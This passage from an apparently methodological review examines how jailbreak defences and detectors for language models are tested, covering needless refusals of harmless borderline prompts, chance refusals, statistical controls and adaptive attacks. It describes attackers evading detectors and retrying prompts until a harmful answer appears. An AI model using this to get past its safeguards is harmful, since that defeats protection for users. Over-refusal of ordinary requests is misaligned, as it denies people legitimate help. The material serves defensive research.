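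This result depends on the low false-alarm rate. Erase-and-check also either blocks a prompt or passes it to the model unchanged, yet its IFEval scores were 26.3% on Vicuna, 21.4% on Llama 2 and 34.4% on Qwen2.5, compared with 47.0%, 38.3% and 61.6% without the filter. By the formula, it must have blocked about 44% of the prompts for each model, which suggests that it blocked the same prompts each time. Kumar and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% or less on their own safe prompts, which were evidently much easier for the filter.

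Robey and colleagues tried to get the same advantage for SmoothLLM with their stricter variant, which also answers the original prompt if the vote finds no jailbreak. Its IFEval scores matched the undefended model's at every q, as expected, because a benign prompt should nearly always pass the vote.

But a jailbreak also passes the vote if the changes break it, and answering the unaltered prompt is dangerous. A refusal is a much better sign of an attack, because altered copies of an ordinary prompt rarely cause one.

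Confused replies therefore protect users under only one of the two designs. In the example with 100 jailbreaks, standard SmoothLLM would benefit from the 35 confused replies because it never sends the original prompt to the model. A detector that changed each prompt once and looked for a refusal would block only 40 prompts and pass the other 60, all of which are known to work in their original form. Its correct ASR would be 60%, the same figure that came from a judge that mislabelled confused replies.

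### Harmless questions that look harmful

Ordinary instructions are easy negatives, meaning benign prompts that a detector has little reason to flag. A request to rewrite an email in capital letters is nothing like the requests a model has learned to refuse, so even many altered versions of it may not trigger a refusal. A low false-alarm rate on AlpacaEval and IFEval shows that a defence rarely flags such instructions, but it provides little information about how often the defence would flag a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's question about poisons.

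For the detective-novel assistant, a request for a list of books published in 1934 would be an easy negative. "Who wrote this novel about a murderer?" would be a harder one, because it resembles the forbidden question without asking for the ending. XSTest contains safe prompts of this kind that look risky, such as one asking for Harry Potter's criminal history, and OR-Bench applies the idea on a larger scale.

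Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, call these "pseudo-malicious prompts" and measured their effect on detectors. They set the detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then replaced those prompts with ones from OR-Bench. The jailbreaks were GCG attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Jailbreaks detected | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, OR-Bench |
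|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99 | 4 | 55 |
| HSF | 38 | 5 | 32 |
| Gradient Cuff | 90 | 5 | 12 |
| SmoothLLM | 95 | 6 | 4 |
| MTK | 95 | 5 | 2 |

SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to assess the prompt, looked almost perfect on ordinary prompts but flagged more than half of the borderline ones. HSF, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values, also did far worse on borderline prompts than on ordinary ones. MTK, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, tracks from layer to layer how close a prompt's internal values are to those of benign examples. It had an advantage because a quarter of its benign examples were borderline prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added borderline prompts to the other detectors' training data, SelfDefend's false alarms fell to 26% and Gradient Cuff's to 8%, but Gradient Cuff then detected only 85% of the jailbreaks.

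SmoothLLM can have a 4% false-alarm rate and still score poorly on ordinary instructions because the rate counts only the prompts that it flags. Users whose prompts aren't flagged can receive a worse answer because SmoothLLM has damaged their question.

Lin and colleagues did not test the noise search on borderline prompts. Gradient Cuff, which works in a similar way, is probably the best available guide to how it might do, and its false-alarm rate more than doubled on such prompts. The noise search could be affected more, because one refusal among many tries is enough to block a prompt.

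The cost also depends on how often the model refuses without any defence. If the model refuses a share r of borderline prompts and the defence blocks a share f of the rest, the total refusal rate is

r + (1 − r) × f.

In the tests by Anonto and colleagues, Llama 2 7B refused 59% of prompts without the defence (r = 59%), and Qwen2.5 7B refused 2%. A defence that blocks 10% of the prompts a model would otherwise answer (f = 10%) would raise total refusals to 63% on Llama 2 and 12% on Qwen2.5. The increase is smaller on Llama 2 only because that model already refused most of the prompts, so a fair test would report f.

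Rewriting defences can also cause needless refusals, because a model may answer one wording of a harmless question and refuse another. Anonto and colleagues note that tests of jailbreak defences usually don't measure whether a defence makes this inconsistency worse. Voting only on whether replies are harmful doesn't prevent these refusals, since a needless refusal and a useful answer both count as harmless. If the model refuses three of ten rewritten copies and the defence picks a harmless reply at random, the user has a 30% chance of a refusal.

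## Comparing a defence with chance and with adaptive attackers

When a model refuses a jailbreak prompt after the prompt is changed, the refusal may be due to chance. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a jailbreak prompt that worked once can fail the next time someone sends it. A defence that tries many changes also gives the model many opportunities to refuse by chance. Before crediting the change, researchers need to know how often the model would have refused without it.

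### Three controls

Three controls measure what chance can do:

1. Send the same jailbreak prompt again, unchanged, as many times as the defence tries altered copies.
2. Replace the defence's changes with random ones of the same size and number.
3. Run the whole defence on benign prompts, including borderline ones that look harmful.

Let u be the model's refusal rate for the unchanged prompt, r its rate after random changes and s its rate after structured ones. Then r − u is the effect of changing the prompt at all, and s − r is the effect of choosing the changes well. If s and r are equal, the defence may still work, but its rules or training add nothing beyond random changes. If u is already high, giving the model the unchanged prompt several times would be a defence that needs fewer resources. Gradient Cuff partly relies on this, since it begins by sampling several replies to it.

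Matching the size of the changes is easy for some defences. A control for AlcaTRAz would insert the same symbols at random positions. A control for the noise search would add noise of the same strength in random directions, with the same number of tries and the same stopping rule. Rewriting is harder to match. A summary may drop half the words of a prompt, but deleting half the words at random would leave nonsense. A rewrite of similar length that keeps the fictional story would be a better control.

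Testing a jailbreak defence requires the unaltered jailbreak prompt as a control, even when the test includes benign prompts. A model may never refuse a question about solar energy, however often a defence alters it, and still refuse an unaltered jailbreak prompt one time in ten. A low false-alarm rate therefore shows that the defence doesn't cause refusals indiscriminately, but not that it caused the refusals of jailbreaks.

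### How much refusals vary by themselves

*The Instability of Safety* provides the most direct measurements, using 876 plain harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the five replies did not all get the same label.

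| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

These percentages are much higher than the chance that any one reply's label differs from the most common label for its request, which was about 6% at temperature 1. Nearly all the variation came from a minority of requests, for which about 30% of replies differed.

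How often labels change also depends on the definition of a refusal. Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once. Counting partial answers as refusals cut this to 11.4%, so more than half of the unstable requests switched only between refusals and partial answers.

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same reply. In practice, Llama 3.1 gave identical text for all five seeds on 73% of requests, and Qwen2.5 did so on only 18%. The likely cause is rounding in the graphics card's arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The judge also added some noise, labelling the replies inconsistently for nine of the 154 requests on which Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies. Researchers who use temperature 0 should therefore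 measure the baseline instead of assuming that it is zero.

All of these requests were plain, so the rates for jailbreak prompts could be higher or lower. They might be higher, since prompts with several sentences were less stable, and so were prompts that a model answered more often. But the models refused most of the requests almost every time, so a higher answer rate usually meant a more even split between answering and refusing, whereas a jailbreak prompt that works every time would be perfectly stable. The rates also depend on the mix of topics. The study counted 89% of requests for copyrighted text as unstable, and these made up about an eighth of the dataset.

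### The arithmetic of repeated trying

As with blocking on any refusal, n independent tries produce at least one refusal with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a refusal on a single try. Suppose the detective-novel assistant refuses an unchanged jailbreak prompt in 5% of samples. Fifty tries would produce at least one refusal 92% of the time, even without any perturbation. With fully deterministic decoding, the assistant would give the same answer, naming the butler, in all 50 tries, and the baseline would be zero. The same detection rate could therefore be well above chance under one setting but no better than chance under another, so a paper needs to report its temperature and other sampling settings.

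Large budgets also hide the differences between methods. The next table gives the percentage chance of at least one refusal for assumed single-try refusal rates of 5%, 12% and 30%.

| Copies sent to the model | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | 5 | 40 | 92 |
| Random changes | 12 | 72 | 99.8 |
| Structured changes | 30 | 97 | over 99.9 |

Here the structured changes are six times as effective as resending the prompt, but after 50 tries almost no difference remains. Comparing single copies, or small numbers of tries, is a much better test of whether the changes themselves help.

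The comparison with chance matters most for the noise search. Lin and colleagues report a detection rate of about 90% after 50 tries, close to what resampling an unchanged prompt with a 5% refusal rate would give. On Vicuna, however, the search needed an average of only 4.5 tries to reach 90% of its final detection rate, whereas a constant 5% chance of refusal would take about 13. A refusal rate near 17% would match that average. Lin and colleagues report neither the decoding temperature nor any resampling of the unchanged prompts, so chance remains a possible explanation.

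Repeated tries raise the refusal rate on benign prompts in the same way. If each altered copy of a benign prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of being refused, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% after 50 tries and 26% after 300. The noise search had a 2% false-alarm rate for Llama 2 on IFEval. If that rate came from 50 tries and every prompt was equally likely to cause an alarm, 300 tries would raise it to about 11%. If the alarms came from a few prompts that Llama 2 nearly refuses anyway, extra tries would add very little. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the false-alarm rate at each number of tries.

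### Prompts that worked once

The way researchers collect jailbreak prompts can raise the baseline further. Suppose an attacker writes 200 prompts, of which 100 work 90% of the time and 100 work 20% of the time. A researcher sends each prompt once and keeps those that worked, which will be about 90 of the stronger prompts and 20 of the weaker ones. If the researcher sends these 110 prompts again without any defence, about 85 will work and 25 will fail. A defence that has no effect could therefore appear to stop about 23% of the jailbreaks in this set.

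Lin and colleagues built their detection test from prompts that had already succeeded, as such a test must. Some of these prompts may have succeeded only by chance, and attacks that stop at the first success make this more likely. PAIR, for example, can make up to 90 attempts on one request. Researchers can correct for this by sending each chosen prompt again several times and calculating the baseline from the new replies only.

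### Testing whether a gap could be luck

Suppose researchers apply structured and random changes to the same 100 jailbreak prompts. The structured changes restore 60 refusals and the random ones restore 50. The results for individual prompts are:

| | Random changes restore a refusal | Random changes do not |
|---|---|---|
| Structured changes restore a refusal | 38 | 22 |
| Structured changes do not | 12 | 28 |

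The 66 prompts on which both methods had the same result provide no information about which is better. McNemar's exact test uses only the other 34. If the methods were equally good, each of these prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (C(34, 22) + C(34, 23) + … + C(34, 34)) / 2^34 ≈ 0.12.

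A gap this large would therefore appear about one time in eight even if the structure made no difference. This evidence is too weak to show that the structured changes are better, but it doesn't show that they are equal. With twice as many prompts and the same proportions, p would fall to about 0.02.

The totals alone are not enough to run this test. If the structured changes had restored 12 refusals that the random ones missed, and missed only two that the random ones restored, the gap would still be ten prompts but p would be 0.013. Most papers on these defences report only totals, so readers can't tell which case applies.

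On GPT-3.5, Lin and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded in 24% of attempts against SemanticSmooth and 12% against DR-Smoothing, both with a trained selector. If they used 50 prompts, as their even percentages suggest, successes fell from 12 to six. The strongest evidence for DR-Smoothing that these counts allow would be six prompts that only it blocked and none that only SemanticSmooth blocked, which gives p = 0.03. A split of seven to one would give p = 0.07. With so few prompts, even halving the attack success rate could easily be luck. The paper also compares the defences on several models and attacks, which makes it more likely that at least one difference looks convincing by chance.

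The coin-toss reasoning assumes that the prompts are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same request. Heverin collected about 1,650 replies for each GPT model from only 65 or 66 original requests, and used a statistical model that groups the replies by request. In a paired test, the simplest solution is to use one jailbreak prompt per request.

### Estimating α for each prompt

One altered copy gives a yes or a no, which is a poor estimate of α, the chance that a copy of that prompt brings a refusal. To do better, researchers have to test many copies of each prompt and report how uncertain the result is. *The Instability of Safety* uses the Wilson interval for its flip rates. For a share p of refusals among n copies, its limits are

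(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three refusals in ten copies give an interval from 11% to 60%. If α were 11%, a majority vote over ten copies would block the attack less than 1% of the time, and if it were 60%, the vote would block it about 84% of the time. Ten copies are enough to run the defence on a prompt, but they say little about how reliable it is. With 30 refusals in 100 copies, the interval narrows to between 22% and 40%, and the chance that the vote succeeds still ranges from 5% to 36%.

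When n tries bring no refusals, the usual textbook confidence interval has zero width, which would imply certainty. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* uses the Agresti–Coull interval, a close relative of the Wilson interval, because many of its attack success rates are near zero. A quick 95% upper limit on the refusal rate after n tries without a refusal is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If ten resamples of an unchanged jailbreak prompt bring no refusal, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%, and at that rate a search with a budget of 50 would find a refusal by luck almost every time. A resampling control therefore needs about as many tries as the defence's budget. Pooling many prompts gives a tighter limit on the average refusal rate, but not on the rate for any one prompt.

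An average can hide prompts that always get through, so a paper could plot α for every prompt, with and without the defence. The plot would distinguish a defence that raises the average from 30% to 60% by bringing the easy prompts to 100% from one that raises α above zero for every prompt.

### Holding out attacks, requests and models

A defence found by search can benefit from luck in another way. Suppose a search tries 300 useless rules on 50 jailbreak prompts, and each prompt has a 5% chance of a refusal whatever the rule. If the results are independent, the best rule will more likely than not appear to restore refusals for at least eight prompts, or 16%. On new prompts, its expected refusal rate would still be 5%. Researchers therefore have to test the chosen rule on prompts not used in the search.

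New prompts from an attack used to build a defence are a weak test of it, because they share that attack's patterns. In the noise-search paper, Lin and colleagues found their anchors using jailbreak prompts from five attacks, then tested the detector on the same five. A stricter design would find the anchors with four attacks and test on the fifth, leaving out each attack in turn. Five attacks are still a small sample. If they were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, a defence that passed all five tests could still fail against up to 45% of attack types, at 95% confidence. Published attacks are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater.

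The harmful requests should differ too. Kaška found that a request's dataset predicts an attack's success better than the attack technique does. If that holds generally, trying a new technique on familiar requests may be a weaker test than trying an old technique on new requests.

Testing a defence on held-out models shows whether it depends on the quirks of one system. Kaška's insertion rule passed a harder version of this test than the noise search's anchors, because the rule worked across very different tokenizers, while the anchors transferred only from one Qwen model to another.

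### Which controls the published tests used

The table covers the main experiments by each defence's developers. None resampled unchanged jailbreak prompts as a control or used a dedicated set of borderline prompts.

| Defence | Comparison with random changes | Benign prompts | Held-out attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | The changes are random | Ordinary | No training | GCG on a stand-in |
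| SemanticSmooth | SmoothLLM | Ordinary | Yes | PAIR, AutoDAN |
| DR-Smoothing | SmoothLLM, damage without repair | Ordinary | Unclear | PAIR |
| Learned insertions | Random deletion | Ordinary | Unclear | None |
| Noise search | SmoothLLM, RESTA, brute-force search | Ordinary | No | PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo |

Few of the random baselines match the defence in the size and number of their changes. The fairest comparison is DR-Smoothing without the repair. Kaška's random-deletion baseline and the voting in RESTA both differ from the defences in more than which changes they make.

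Zhang and colleagues' tests on borderline prompts filled one of the gaps. In separate tests with adaptive attacks, they first set the thresholds of four detectors so that each detector flagged 5% of 200 benign prompts. Fixing the thresholds in advance stops researchers from choosing the settings that give the best results on the attacks. But 5% is only ten prompts here, so a detector's true false-alarm rate could be between about 3% and 9%.

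### Why old jailbreak prompts overstate protection

Most of the attack success rates reported for these defences come from prompts that researchers built against an undefended model. GCG and PAIR both keep the prompts that work on the model they are attacking, so their output is fitted to that model without the defence. Perturbing such a prompt can stop it from working even when another prompt, equally easy to find, would have survived the perturbation. A low success rate on old prompts therefore shows that the defence breaks those prompts, but gives little indication of whether an attacker could write others that work.

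In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences. Their attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

A fair adaptive test begins after the defender has fixed every part of the defence, including its budget and thresholds. The attacker should know all these settings, but not the random changes the defence will make. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes a more limited attacker, who also can't adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies within a single run of SmoothLLM. This is realistic because users never see those copies, but they do see the final reply and can revise the prompt before sending it again. The fitted curves behind the paper's guarantee describe ordinary GCG and PAIR prompts, and a prompt revised against SmoothLLM might be much less fragile.

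The attack also has to run against the complete system, including the vote and the rule for choosing the final reply. Lin and colleagues leave adaptive GCG out of the DR-Smoothing paper because gradients don't pass through their defence, but an attacker could still use a differentiable stand-in for the defence or a search method that doesn't need gradients.

The effort put into an attack matters as much as its design. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises tests that use weak optimisation methods, and argues for attackers who adapt their strategy to the defence and spend considerable resources. A paper can show this effort by plotting the attack success rate against the number of queries, for both the defended and undefended models. If the defended model's curve is still rising when the test ends, the final success rate is only a lower limit. Since a real attacker could also reuse old prompts,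 researchers should count the defence as having failed on a request if either an old prompt or an adaptive one works.

To beat a detector, a single prompt has to produce a harmful answer and escape detection. Zhang and colleagues calculate an evasion success rate by multiplying the ASR by the share of prompts that the detector misses, both measured on the adaptive prompts. An attacker may have to weaken a jailbreak to hide it, in which case the detection rate alone would exaggerate the danger. That didn't happen with HiddenDetect, which checks the model's internal values for the refusal signal. Adaptive attacks on it had an evasion success rate of 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

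Finally, a test should let the attacker try again. Suppose a defence draws new random changes for every message and blocks a particular jailbreak prompt 95% of the time. An attacker who sends that prompt 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, calculated in the same way as the defender's chance of a lucky refusal. Retrying can work even without a jailbreak. In *The Instability of Safety*, about 13% of pairs of a plain harmful request and a model produced at least one full answer across the 20 settings. For those pairs, the median expected number of queries before a full answer was two. A defender could make retrying harder by storing the verdict for each prompt or limiting repeated attempts from one account. An attacker might respond by changing a word each time, so a test of these defences should allow that too.
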